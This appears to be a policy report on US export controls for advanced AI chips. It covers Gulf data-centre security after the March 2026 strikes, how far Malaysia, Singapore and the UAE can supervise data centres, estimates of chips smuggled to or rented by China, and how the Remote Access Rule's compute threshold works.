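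G42 says the framework was "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. This could mean that BIS inspected and approved the framework, or that G42 wrote it to follow BIS guidelines and somebody else approved it. The Commerce Department's statement, as Pietsch reports it, mentions security requirements but does not name the framework. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* repeats G42's description nearly word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

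Outsiders can confirm that the US government allowed G42 to buy the chips and later put it on the approved list. Officials presumably saw some evidence of security first. But those decisions also reflected investment and military ties, and outsiders can't tell from them which safeguards G42 has in place.

It is also unclear whether the framework still binds G42. If it was binding because of the conditions of the 2025 licence, it may not cover chips that G42 has bought without a licence. In its statement on the July 2026 rule, G42 promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards" but did not name the framework. The company has good commercial reasons to keep its promise, including that its status lapses in April 2027. It could settle many doubts by publishing a list of controls and a yearly certificate from an independent assessor, even with sensitive details left out.

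### The March 2026 strikes

None of these standards would have stopped the most serious known damage to Gulf data centres. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes hit two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE and damaged two of its cloud zones there, according to EnterpriseAM. A zone is a data centre or group of data centres with its own power and network, so a fire or flood in one should leave the others working. Amazon had opened its UAE region in 2022 with three zones. In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to resources and data held only in one of those zones.

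Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said they had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it had "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military". Whether or not that was true, they cited the site's American connection as the reason to attack it. An American operator may therefore make a data centre more likely to be attacked, as well as safer from theft.

Private owners can do little about missiles, because air defence depends on the host government and its allies. They can stop trucks and intruders with fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers. Security consultants quoted by EnterpriseAM put the cost of these at $5 million to $20 million, a small sum for a site worth billions. June Park, the political economist, says it is valid to debate whether exposure to attack should affect a country's access to chips, and that the attacks have now demonstrated the risk.

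A destroyed data centre, unlike a stolen one, gives the exporting government's rivals no computing power. Even so, at the costs and densities reported for Abu Dhabi, a strike that wrecked 200 megawatts would destroy about $6 billion of buildings and equipment, including some 70,000 GB300s. An AI developer with a copy of its model elsewhere could recover the model quickly, but it would have to wait for new chips and a new building.

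A strike also makes theft easier to hide, since a dishonest operator could report working chips as destroyed. To catch this, someone would have to match serial numbers to the wreckage, possibly during the war.

The case against putting a large share of an operator's compute in one region is therefore strong, however much Washington trusts the UAE. Emirati officials now expect to spread the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites, which would limit the damage from one missile. This would help less in a long war, as the strikes on two UAE sites and the claimed attack in Bahrain suggest. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited a company to placing 7 per cent of its compute in any one middle-tier country, which would have reduced this exposure, though that wasn't its purpose. But a company could still have put 7 per cent each in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, a total of 21 per cent within range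 of the same enemy, and stayed under the overall limit of 25 per cent.

Backups abroad reduce the risk of losing data but increase the number of copies to guard. This is not a major problem for most business data, but backing up secret model weights conflicts with the advice of RAND's researchers, who recommend that developers keep copies on a small number of closely watched systems.

A global cloud company such as Amazon can use its other sites, usually abroad, as backups, but a government that runs its own data centres may have nowhere else to move its work, according to Jesse Marks, a consultant interviewed by EnterpriseAM. Partners that want to control their own computing power therefore give up some of the resilience a foreign cloud company could offer.

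### Can an American site abroad be as safe as one at home?

Most of the UAE's chips were supposed to go to American operators, so the security of the chips and the models on them depends heavily on whether those companies can protect a site in Abu Dhabi as effectively as one in Texas.

One argument that a partner can protect chips and models is that hackers can attack a data center from anywhere, whether it is in the United States or abroad. An American company operating in both places can use the same software, security team and staff checks, and its managers answer to American courts. A badly run site in Texas may be less safe than a well-run one abroad. The company can also keep the encryption keys in the United States and withdraw them if something goes wrong.

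Sceptics reply that whoever controls the territory can get round much of this. The host state can order a company to open its doors, detain or threaten local employees, or cut off the electricity. Marks says that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. Encryption offers partial protection, because modern processors can keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it. But in October 2025 a group including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from such systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD regard attacks of that kind as outside what their products defend against. A host government could arrange such access more easily than anyone except the operator.

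BIS has at times taken a middle position. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an approved company could store the most advanced controlled weights in a middle-tier country if the facility met the main security requirements and a company from a top-tier country owned or operated it. Training such a model there needed separate permission. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted weights stored abroad to be kept under stringent security and the largest clusters to be built where the risk of diversion or misuse was low. BIS evidently thought a trusted operator could make up for the risk of storing a finished model in a riskier location, though it also wanted to keep frontier development at home for other reasons.

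The November 2026 rule makes a similar distinction. According to WilmerHale, it exempts recipients with American headquarters from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, but its control on remote access makes no exception for American-run data centres. An American parent company is apparently enough to ease the worry that chips will disappear, but it doesn't determine who will use them.

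A treaty could limit the host's legal power. Estonia keeps copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. The United States could ask for similar rights over American sites in the Gulf. But Marks calls it "a big ask" for a country to accept sensitive work on its territory that it cannot see. Estonia and Luxembourg are also both members of the European Union. And a treaty would work only while the host government chose to honour it.

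The sceptics are right that a foreign site can't fully match a domestic one, because no operator can remove the host state's physical power. How much this matters depends on what the site holds. The UAE has strong reasons not to seize American chips openly, since it would lose future supplies and damage a military partnership it relies on. It has much weaker reasons not to copy a model secretly, because the US government might never find out. The US government could therefore reasonably allow large numbers of chips at American-run sites in the Gulf while asking developers to keep the weights of their newest models at home. Gulf customers could still use those models over a network, though they would face a short delay and depend on servers in another country.

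## Whether a partner government can supervise its data centres

The US government can attach conditions to a chip export, but it has no police powers in Johor or Abu Dhabi. If an operator refuses entry or chips go missing, only the host government can search the building, question the staff under local law and stop a container at the port. Officials deciding on a large export therefore have to assess the partner's government as well as its companies.

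Suppose a tenant in a Malaysian data centre imports 1,000 advanced chips and ships 200 of them to China a year later. To catch this, Malaysia needs a law that makes the export to China an offence, and the law should also cover chips that only pass through the country. Customs officers need a record of how many chips came in and which model they were. Inspectors need the power to enter the data centre and count the chips, and enough training to tell one server from another. Company records must show who owns the tenant, because a firm that closes after one deal may have the same owner as the firm that makes the next deal. Ministers must also be willing to act against a business even if it pays rent, buys electricity and employs people.

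Most of these powers are useless if the tenant keeps all 1,000 chips in place and rents them to a Chinese company, because no goods cross a border. To supervise such rentals, the government needs a law that requires operators to identify and report their customers.

### Malaysia

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export, re-export, tranship or transit high-performance US AI chips, according to a trade ministry statement of 13 November 2026 in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Importing the chips needs no permit, so the ministry cannot use permit records to work out how many should be in the country.

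The permit rule followed American pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said in March 2025 that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Monitoring them all is hard because Malaysia also builds servers for export, so customs officers have to pick out the illegal shipments from a large legal trade. Super Micro's new capacity in Johor alone can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to the market-research firm TrendForce (2025).

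Malaysia has caught some suspected export-control violations. Officers at the country's main airport seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips in June 2026 and another 30, worth about $12.2 million, in October, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If each server held eight GPUs, the two seizures would total about 800 chips.

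The government knows much less about what happens inside data centres. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a planned law that would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He also wants to know who operates each site and where it is, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Of the 117 projects Malaysia has approved, 55 are running. The GPU disclosure requirement will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry is drafting the data-centre bill and expects to put it before Parliament in 2027.

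Electricity use is a poor check on the number of chips. At the 1.8 to 3.3 kilowatts per GPU implied by the Gulf figures, a site drawing 50 megawatts could hold between about 15,000 and 28,000 GPUs. Removing 200 of them would change the load by about 1 per cent, which an ordinary change in workload could easily mask. Power data would be better for detecting a site that its operator reports as full but that draws almost nothing.

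Serial numbers would be more useful, but the minister did not say whether operators would have to report them. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte used serial numbers in November 2026 to trace a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips, found in Shanghai, to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack legally in late 2025. Malaysia's government did not have equivalent records. On the day Gigabyte announced its finding, Johari was urging Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer checks, a supplier's inquiries into who its customers are and what they will do with the goods.

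The Shanghai rack also raises doubts about the law. Malaysia's 2025 permit rule was already in force when the rack was delivered, so anyone exporting it from Malaysia after that would have needed a permit. Yet The Rakyat Post says the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop chip re-exports, and the Digital Ministry is studying which existing laws it could use. One possible reason is that the permit rule relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act, and the chips were not yet on the list of controlled goods.

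Rented computing power is even harder for Malaysia to supervise. The trade ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that this was understandable, since operators had never had to disclose such information and most had promised their clients confidentiality. Some operators provide only space and power to tenants who bring their own servers, and may not know who ends up using the computing power.

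It is also uncertain how far ministers are willing to go. On 12 November Johari told reporters that some tenants had imported GPUs and then re-exported them (Malaysiakini, *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口*, 2026). Six days later he said Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). The home minister disclosed that police had been investigating alleged diversion through Malaysia since April 2025 (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*). The airport seizures show that Malaysia will act against smugglers at the border, but there is less evidence that it will act against a large data-centre tenant.

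### Singapore

Singapore has brought more people to court. Police raided 22 locations in February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The latest charges, not yet tested in court, concern 917 servers that two companies bought between May 2024 and February 2025.

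The prosecutors are relying on ordinary criminal law, mainly fraud. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country does not enforce unilateral US export controls but will prosecute fraud and other breaches of its own laws, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Relying on these laws works well against a buyer who lied to an American server company about who would use the servers, but may not work if the buyer made no false statements.

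Singapore also has trouble tracking goods once they leave. In March 2025 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said servers in one of these cases had gone to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, adding that Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information. Twenty months later, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, Singapore's police were asking much the same question about other servers, which had passed through on their way to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market.

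Shanmugam described a problem that any transit country would have. Singapore can find out what left its port and Malaysia can find out what arrived, but neither can track a server's full route without the other's records.

Ownership is also hard to verify. Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE require companies to report who controls them, but a declared owner may be acting for someone else. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that works from public records, traced the owners of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under US investigation, and could say only that they "may have ties" to China.

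### The UAE

Much less is public about the UAE. Its 2021 federal law on goods relevant to weapons proliferation covers re-export and transit, but it is unclear whether the law applies to AI chips. Many of the public assurances are promises by the company G42 about its own conduct, which do not substitute for government supervision. For example, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a framework for securing American AI infrastructure that G42 announced in February 2026.

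The UAE should find it easier than Malaysia to learn what is installed in its data centres, because a few large companies with close ties to the state run much of the local industry. The same ties make it harder to punish violations. If Just Security is right that G42 belongs to the national security adviser, an Emirati inspector who found chips missing there would have to report one of the country's most powerful officials. A Malaysian minister who closes a data centre loses investment, but probably doesn't have to act against another senior official.

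The UAE was not among the five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security singled out for diversion risk, but this is weak evidence about Emirati supervision because the UAE already had its own licence requirement. In March 2025 CNA mentioned a US Commerce Department inquiry that had tracked organised chip smuggling from the UAE and Malaysia.

| | Malaysia | Singapore | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
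| Re-export and transit | Permit for US AI chips since July 2025 | Own laws only; no enforcement of unilateral US controls | General law since 2021; coverage of AI chips unclear |
| Customs data | No import permit, so no count from permits | Can trace goods only as far as its border | Unclear |
| Inspection of data centres | Ministry visits; disclosure law planned | Police searches in criminal cases | Unclear |
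| Knowledge of final users | No details yet of customers in China | Unclear | Unclear |
| Action so far | Servers seized; police inquiry since April 2025 | Five people and six companies charged | Little on public record |

Singapore has the best record of acting on what it finds, and Malaysia has the most specific rule on chips. There is too little evidence to rank the UAE, which is a problem because it has the most generous access of the three. It is unclear how many officials in any of these countries are trained to inspect an AI data centre.

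### How much compute is diverted?

Documented shipments are only a small part of the trade. C4ADS found records of 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

The largest systematic estimate of chip smuggling to China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of all the compute in China.

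Epoch AI reached this number by blending two estimates. For the first, based on exports, it added up alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025, discounted them for false claims and chips that never arrived, and scaled up the total on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion is discovered. This gave about 530,000. For the second, based on the Chinese market, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each was thought to handle, which gave about 700,000.

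The weakest input is the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The list of cases also depends heavily on two allegations, which account for nine-tenths of its roughly 282,000 H100 equivalents. One is based on a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other on a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites.

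Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100 equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its grey-market model. ChinaTalk also raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case broke.

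Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it could also have innocent causes, since countries often record the same goods differently, especially when they travel through a third port. Any customs service could still make this comparison every year.

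Malaysia's seizures are small by any of these estimates. The roughly 800 chips that Malaysian officers stopped in 2026 equal about 0.3 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 for 2025.

### How much is rented?

Chinese companies probably get more compute from rental than from smuggling, but the estimates for rental are even rougher. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up ranges for known or reported clusters, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones. The most important known or reported cluster is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor. The total includes data centres in America and Europe, so partner governments could not supervise all of it.

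King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set bounds instead. She added up reported rentals to get a minimum of about 670,000 H100 equivalents. For the maximum, she started with the roughly 20 million sold since 2022 and subtracted those not available for commercial rent, including those American AI laboratories use, which left about 9 million. She thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range, if press reports are accurate.

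| Estimate | Route | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | Diversion | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Diversion | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Diversion | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Rental | Early 2026 | 1.03 million H100 equivalents | 600,000–1.8 million |
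| King, May 2026 | Rental | Early 2026 | Probably near the minimum | 670,000–9 million |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk compare chips by their 8-bit performance, so the newest chips count for somewhat less than they would in TPP. King's range gives outer limits, not a confidence interval.

The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so it is hard to accept ChinaTalk's suggestion that network delay makes the rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In a smaller rental, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one.

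### Why rental grew in Southeast Asia

Chinese chips were less suitable for training, so Chinese developers had an obvious reason to rent American ones as long as that appeared to be legal. The National Law Review explains that the October 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but left unclear whether this included selling computing time to such a company. In May 2026, Tan still described the rentals as "perfectly legal", even from data centres inside the United States.

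Tan thinks Chinese companies preferred data centres outside the United States because Washington has more power to collect intelligence on its own soil. Southeast Asia was close to China and was building data centres quickly. American cloud companies alone were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years at a time, so builders could count on the income.

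BIS could have restricted rental earlier through conditions on chip licences. Tan suggests that it held back partly because rental kept customers for American companies, let Washington see some of what Chinese developers were doing, and left Washington something to restrict later. BIS now says the 2023 rule already covered data centres that mainly serve Chinese companies, so host governments that had welcomed those data centres might reasonably ask why nobody told them.

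### The Oracle and Tencent lease

The biggest known cancellation came before the Remote Access Rule. On 4 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled a five-year lease worth about $7 billion with Tencent, the Chinese internet company, after US officials raised concerns. The lease would have given Tencent about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia. Reuters repeated the report in *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) but could not verify it. Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to requests for comment. Bloomberg's *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says* also relies on the Financial Times report.

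The Financial Times also reported that officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips. American pressure may therefore not have been the only reason for the cancellation.

None of these reports describes a host government taking part in the decision. US officials could approach Oracle directly because it is an American company, but they would have had less influence over a Malaysian or Singaporean operator with the same customer. Other leases by Chinese companies continued, including large ones that ByteDance and Alibaba hold with American providers, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026).

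### What partner governments object to

Their most obvious objection is the cost. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and its builders won a record $4.4 billion of data-centre contracts in 2026. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that analysts expect American customers to keep the builders busy, so most of the loss will fall on operators with customers linked to China. But honest buyers may suffer too, because Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US rule took effect.

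Concerns about sovereignty are harder to resolve with money. Tan warns that American rules on foreign data centres extend US authority over infrastructure on other countries' soil. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take them into account. By the end of the month, a deputy minister had told Parliament that the government had directed operators using the most advanced chips to follow the BIS rule, so Malaysia was helping to apply a foreign regulation that BIS can still change.

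This objection has a good answer in the case of diversion, because Malaysia has its own permit law, and a smuggler who ignores it breaks Malaysian law regardless of US policy. But a Chinese company that rents servers in Johor may have done nothing that Malaysia forbids. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari, asked about a company that buys GPUs for its own data centres, said he could not see what law he would use to investigate it. To stop such rentals, a host government would have to pass a law, mainly for the benefit of American security, against business it had encouraged.

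Partners also complain that Washington expects them to act on evidence they don't have. Johari wanted to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone of re-exporting chips, saying, "We cannot simply accuse." Singapore had also asked for American documents as evidence, because the companies that supplied the servers had links to the United States. The US government may have good reasons to withhold evidence during investigations, but it cannot then treat a partner's failure to prosecute as proof of bad faith.

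## The conditions attached to licences

If a host government can't or won't supervise a data centre, the United States can still impose conditions on the companies that want its chips. BIS writes these conditions into individual licences and into exemptions, which let a company buy without a licence as long as it keeps meeting the terms. The exemptions are published in the regulations, but most licence terms are secret.

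| What the condition binds | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or operator | Buyers in Malaysia and four other countries need no licence if they have a US parent | In force |
| Location | Some cloud companies had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries | Withdrawn |
| Users | Licences limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE | Terms secret |
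| Purpose | Data centres may rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies for recommendation systems alone | In force |
| Quantity | A product's shipments to China and Macau may be at most half its US shipments | In force |
| Specifications | An independent laboratory must check every shipment to China under the same policy | In force |
| Rival equipment | G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment | Terms secret |
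| Reporting | Suppliers of US-owned sites in five countries must report every month | In force |
| Duration | The exemption for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise | In force |

The location term was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the text on CustomsMobile, companies with universal approval also had to tell BIS about data centres they planned in new countries, and BIS could demand a licence or extra conditions before chips went there. The rule also required some buyers in the top tier to certify that they would not transfer chips outside that tier. Renting out computing power over a network counted as such a transfer, according to JD Supra, a legal-publishing site. For orders above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

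The terms on quantity and testing come from the January 2026 policy on chips for China (Federal Register, 2026). The limit on quantity rises with American sales, unlike a fixed cap in TPP. A qualified third-party laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States, so BIS does not rely only on the seller's word that they meet the technical limits. BIS could attach either term to a partner's licence.

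### What is secret about the Gulf licences

The Commerce Department has not published the requirements attached to its November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain, so outsiders don't know which buildings may hold the chips, how often the companies must report, when the licences expire or what counts as a breach. They know about the limits on Chinese remote access and the investment-matching terms only from Just Security and the press.

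The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, keeps information about licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The Secretary could therefore publish the rules on customers and reporting.

### G42's promises on Chinese equipment

G42 began loosening its ties with China before it received large numbers of American chips. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security arrangement the two companies had discussed with the US government. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Microsoft said the companies' assurances to the American and Emirati governments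 were binding.

The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers only servers and network switches or also cameras, phones and software, or who checks that the equipment is gone. June Park's statement that G42 has divested from Huawei suggests that the company kept at least part of its promise. But the promise binds only G42. Emirati mobile operators built their 5G networks partly with Huawei equipment, and customers may reach a G42 data centre through those networks.

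The US government has a security reason for such terms, since a supplier's engineers may gain access to the machines they maintain. It also has a commercial reason, since G42 must replace the equipment it removes, and much of the replacement equipment will be American. The two reasons are hard to separate in practice.

In May 2025, BIS issued guidance warning that firms had probably designed or made certain Chinese AI chips with US technology and without the necessary licence (Mondaq, *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement*, 2025). Using such a chip could break US rules, so any data centre that already had some would need to stop using them until it knew that BIS had authorised them. This makes G42's promise less important for AI chips, but it still matters for Huawei switches and storage, which the guidance does not cover.

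### The 12 million TPP threshold

The Remote Access Rule turns a condition on users into a general requirement. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the site provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for companies from restricted countries. A company is from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. No licence exceptions apply unless BIS creates one, according to the National Law Review.

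BIS does not convert the threshold into a quantity of hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed it, at 15,832 TPP each. That is 95 servers with eight GPUs each. It also calculates that four GB300 racks exceed the threshold, at 54,000 TPP per GPU. At the 60,000 TPP implied by CSIS's conversion, three racks would be enough, so a seller near the threshold needs the manufacturer's exact figure.

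WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. It is less than half of what one buyer could have received each year under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, though that limit applied to shipments and the new one applies to access. The threshold is also far too low to separate frontier training from ordinary business, since 758 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

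A better reason for a low threshold is that the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to control compute for running advanced models as well as for training them, and running or adapting a model can take far fewer chips. A low threshold also limits how much compute a customer can collect through many small rentals. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators would have 15,000 without any operator exceeding the threshold, but it would find them hard to use for one large training run.

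BIS adds up compute across "linked data centres", so operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading one customer's chips over several buildings. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The links can be digital or physical. Most large cloud companies connect their sites in some way, so it is unclear how much sharing makes two sites count as one. Morrison Foerster suggest operators consider keeping compute for restricted-country customers separate from the rest.

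The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips installed in Virginia have not been exported, and the regulations define a "transfer" as a change within a foreign country. A Chinese company may therefore still be able to rent computing power in Virginia that an operator in Johor would need a licence to provide. The US government can monitor and interrupt domestic rentals more easily, but Malaysian operators could reasonably see the difference in treatment as protection for their American competitors.

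### Customers' customers and the duty to ask

Restricted-country companies may access compute through a customer that looks unconnected to them. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand and uses them to train a model for a bank in Shanghai. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts this as access "for" the bank. It also counts a customer that takes part in such training or provides models to a restricted-country company. The category of model providers could be very wide, because many AI developers sell the same model to customers in dozens of countries. BIS has not explained in the rule's preamble how much of a developer's compute counts if only one of its hundred customers is Chinese.

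A supplier can't escape by avoiding the answer. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS now expects the supplier to work through several steps:

1. Obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, and keep it so that BIS can see it.
2. Confirm that those checks cover ownership and control of the customers by people or companies from restricted countries, whether direct or indirect.
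3. Treat a refusal or inability to answer as a warning sign. Unless the supplier resolves it, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.
4. If no licence is needed, tell the recipient that a later change to a prohibited use will require one and that it must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

The presumption matters most in places such as Malaysia, where most operators had promised their clients confidentiality. An operator that keeps the promise may now lose its supply of chips. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that data centres must examine the parties, end uses and access arrangements closely enough to stop companies from hiding a Chinese connection through spin-offs or restructurings. Katten advise operators to write contracts that ban resale and restricted-country use and allow them to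 audit a customer or cut it off.

Lawyers disagree about which customers trigger the licence requirement. Most say it depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes any entity that is located in a restricted country or is owned or controlled by someone there. A German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary would probably not count on the first reading, because its ultimate parent is German, but it would on Jones Day's. The broader description is closer to the questions that suppliers must ask about customers than to the licence requirement itself. BIS may want suppliers to collect more information than they need for the final decision.

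### When use changes later

A data centre's customers can change long after its chips arrive. If a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen, BIS treats the change as a new transfer within Thailand. Whoever makes the transfer must get a licence, even if they bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original export. BIS can also tell a company directly that it needs a licence for particular shipments.

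Data centres that were already providing a significant volume of compute to restricted-country companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to continue. Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor appears to be covered, unless ByteDance uses it only for recommendations. BIS does not define "significant" here, though A&O Shearman, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), expects it to include anything above 12 million TPP.

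The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the operator to obtain the licence within 90 days, although A&O Shearman call this period an application window. The government normally allows itself up to 90 days to decide an application, and can pause that period while it waits for more information. An operator that applied in December could therefore miss the deadline through no fault of its own. BIS threatens operators that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions". WilmerHale point out that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

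BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that most direct sales to restricted-country companies face. ByteDance might therefore get approval to rent chips in Johor that it could not buy for its own building there. One defence of this difference is that an operator can cut off a tenant's access, but nobody can easily recover chips the tenant owns.

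### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to compute that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content to users, as TikTok does when it chooses the next video. The definition excludes any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations. A shop's chatbot that talks with customers before suggesting shoes would not qualify. A cluster that ranks videos during the day and trains a chatbot at night would not qualify either.

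According to Katten, to use the exemption a supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it receives and what checks the supplier made. Katten also notes that the regulation puts no time limit on the exemption, which contradicts BIS's statement in the preamble that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The regulatory text normally prevails, but Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

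The exemption keeps American chips in a profitable business that BIS considers a lesser security threat. It also depends on the customer's honesty, because an H100 that ranks videos can be switched to training a language model just by changing the software.

### A worked example: 400 H100s each for two affiliates

Suppose a data centre in Thailand rents 400 H100s to each of two affiliates of one Chinese parent. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the arithmetic is:

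400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP for each affiliate

2 × 6,332,800 = 12,665,600 TPP for both

Neither affiliate alone comes near the threshold, but together they exceed it by 665,600 TPP, the equivalent of about 42 H100s. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on how BIS adds up its customers' TPP.

| Way of counting | Two affiliates of one parent | Two unrelated Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
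| Each legal entity separately | No licence | No licence |
| Each corporate group together | Licence | No licence |
| All restricted-country customers together | Licence | Licence |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's own summary supports more than one of these methods. It describes the trigger as access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. The term "aggregate TPP" does not show which method is meant, because it refers to adding up chips rather than customers. In WilmerHale's summary, BIS counts the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which fits the third method best. Katten advise tracking compute for each customer group, which fits the second. Morrison Foerster list how to calculate the total among the main issues for public comment.

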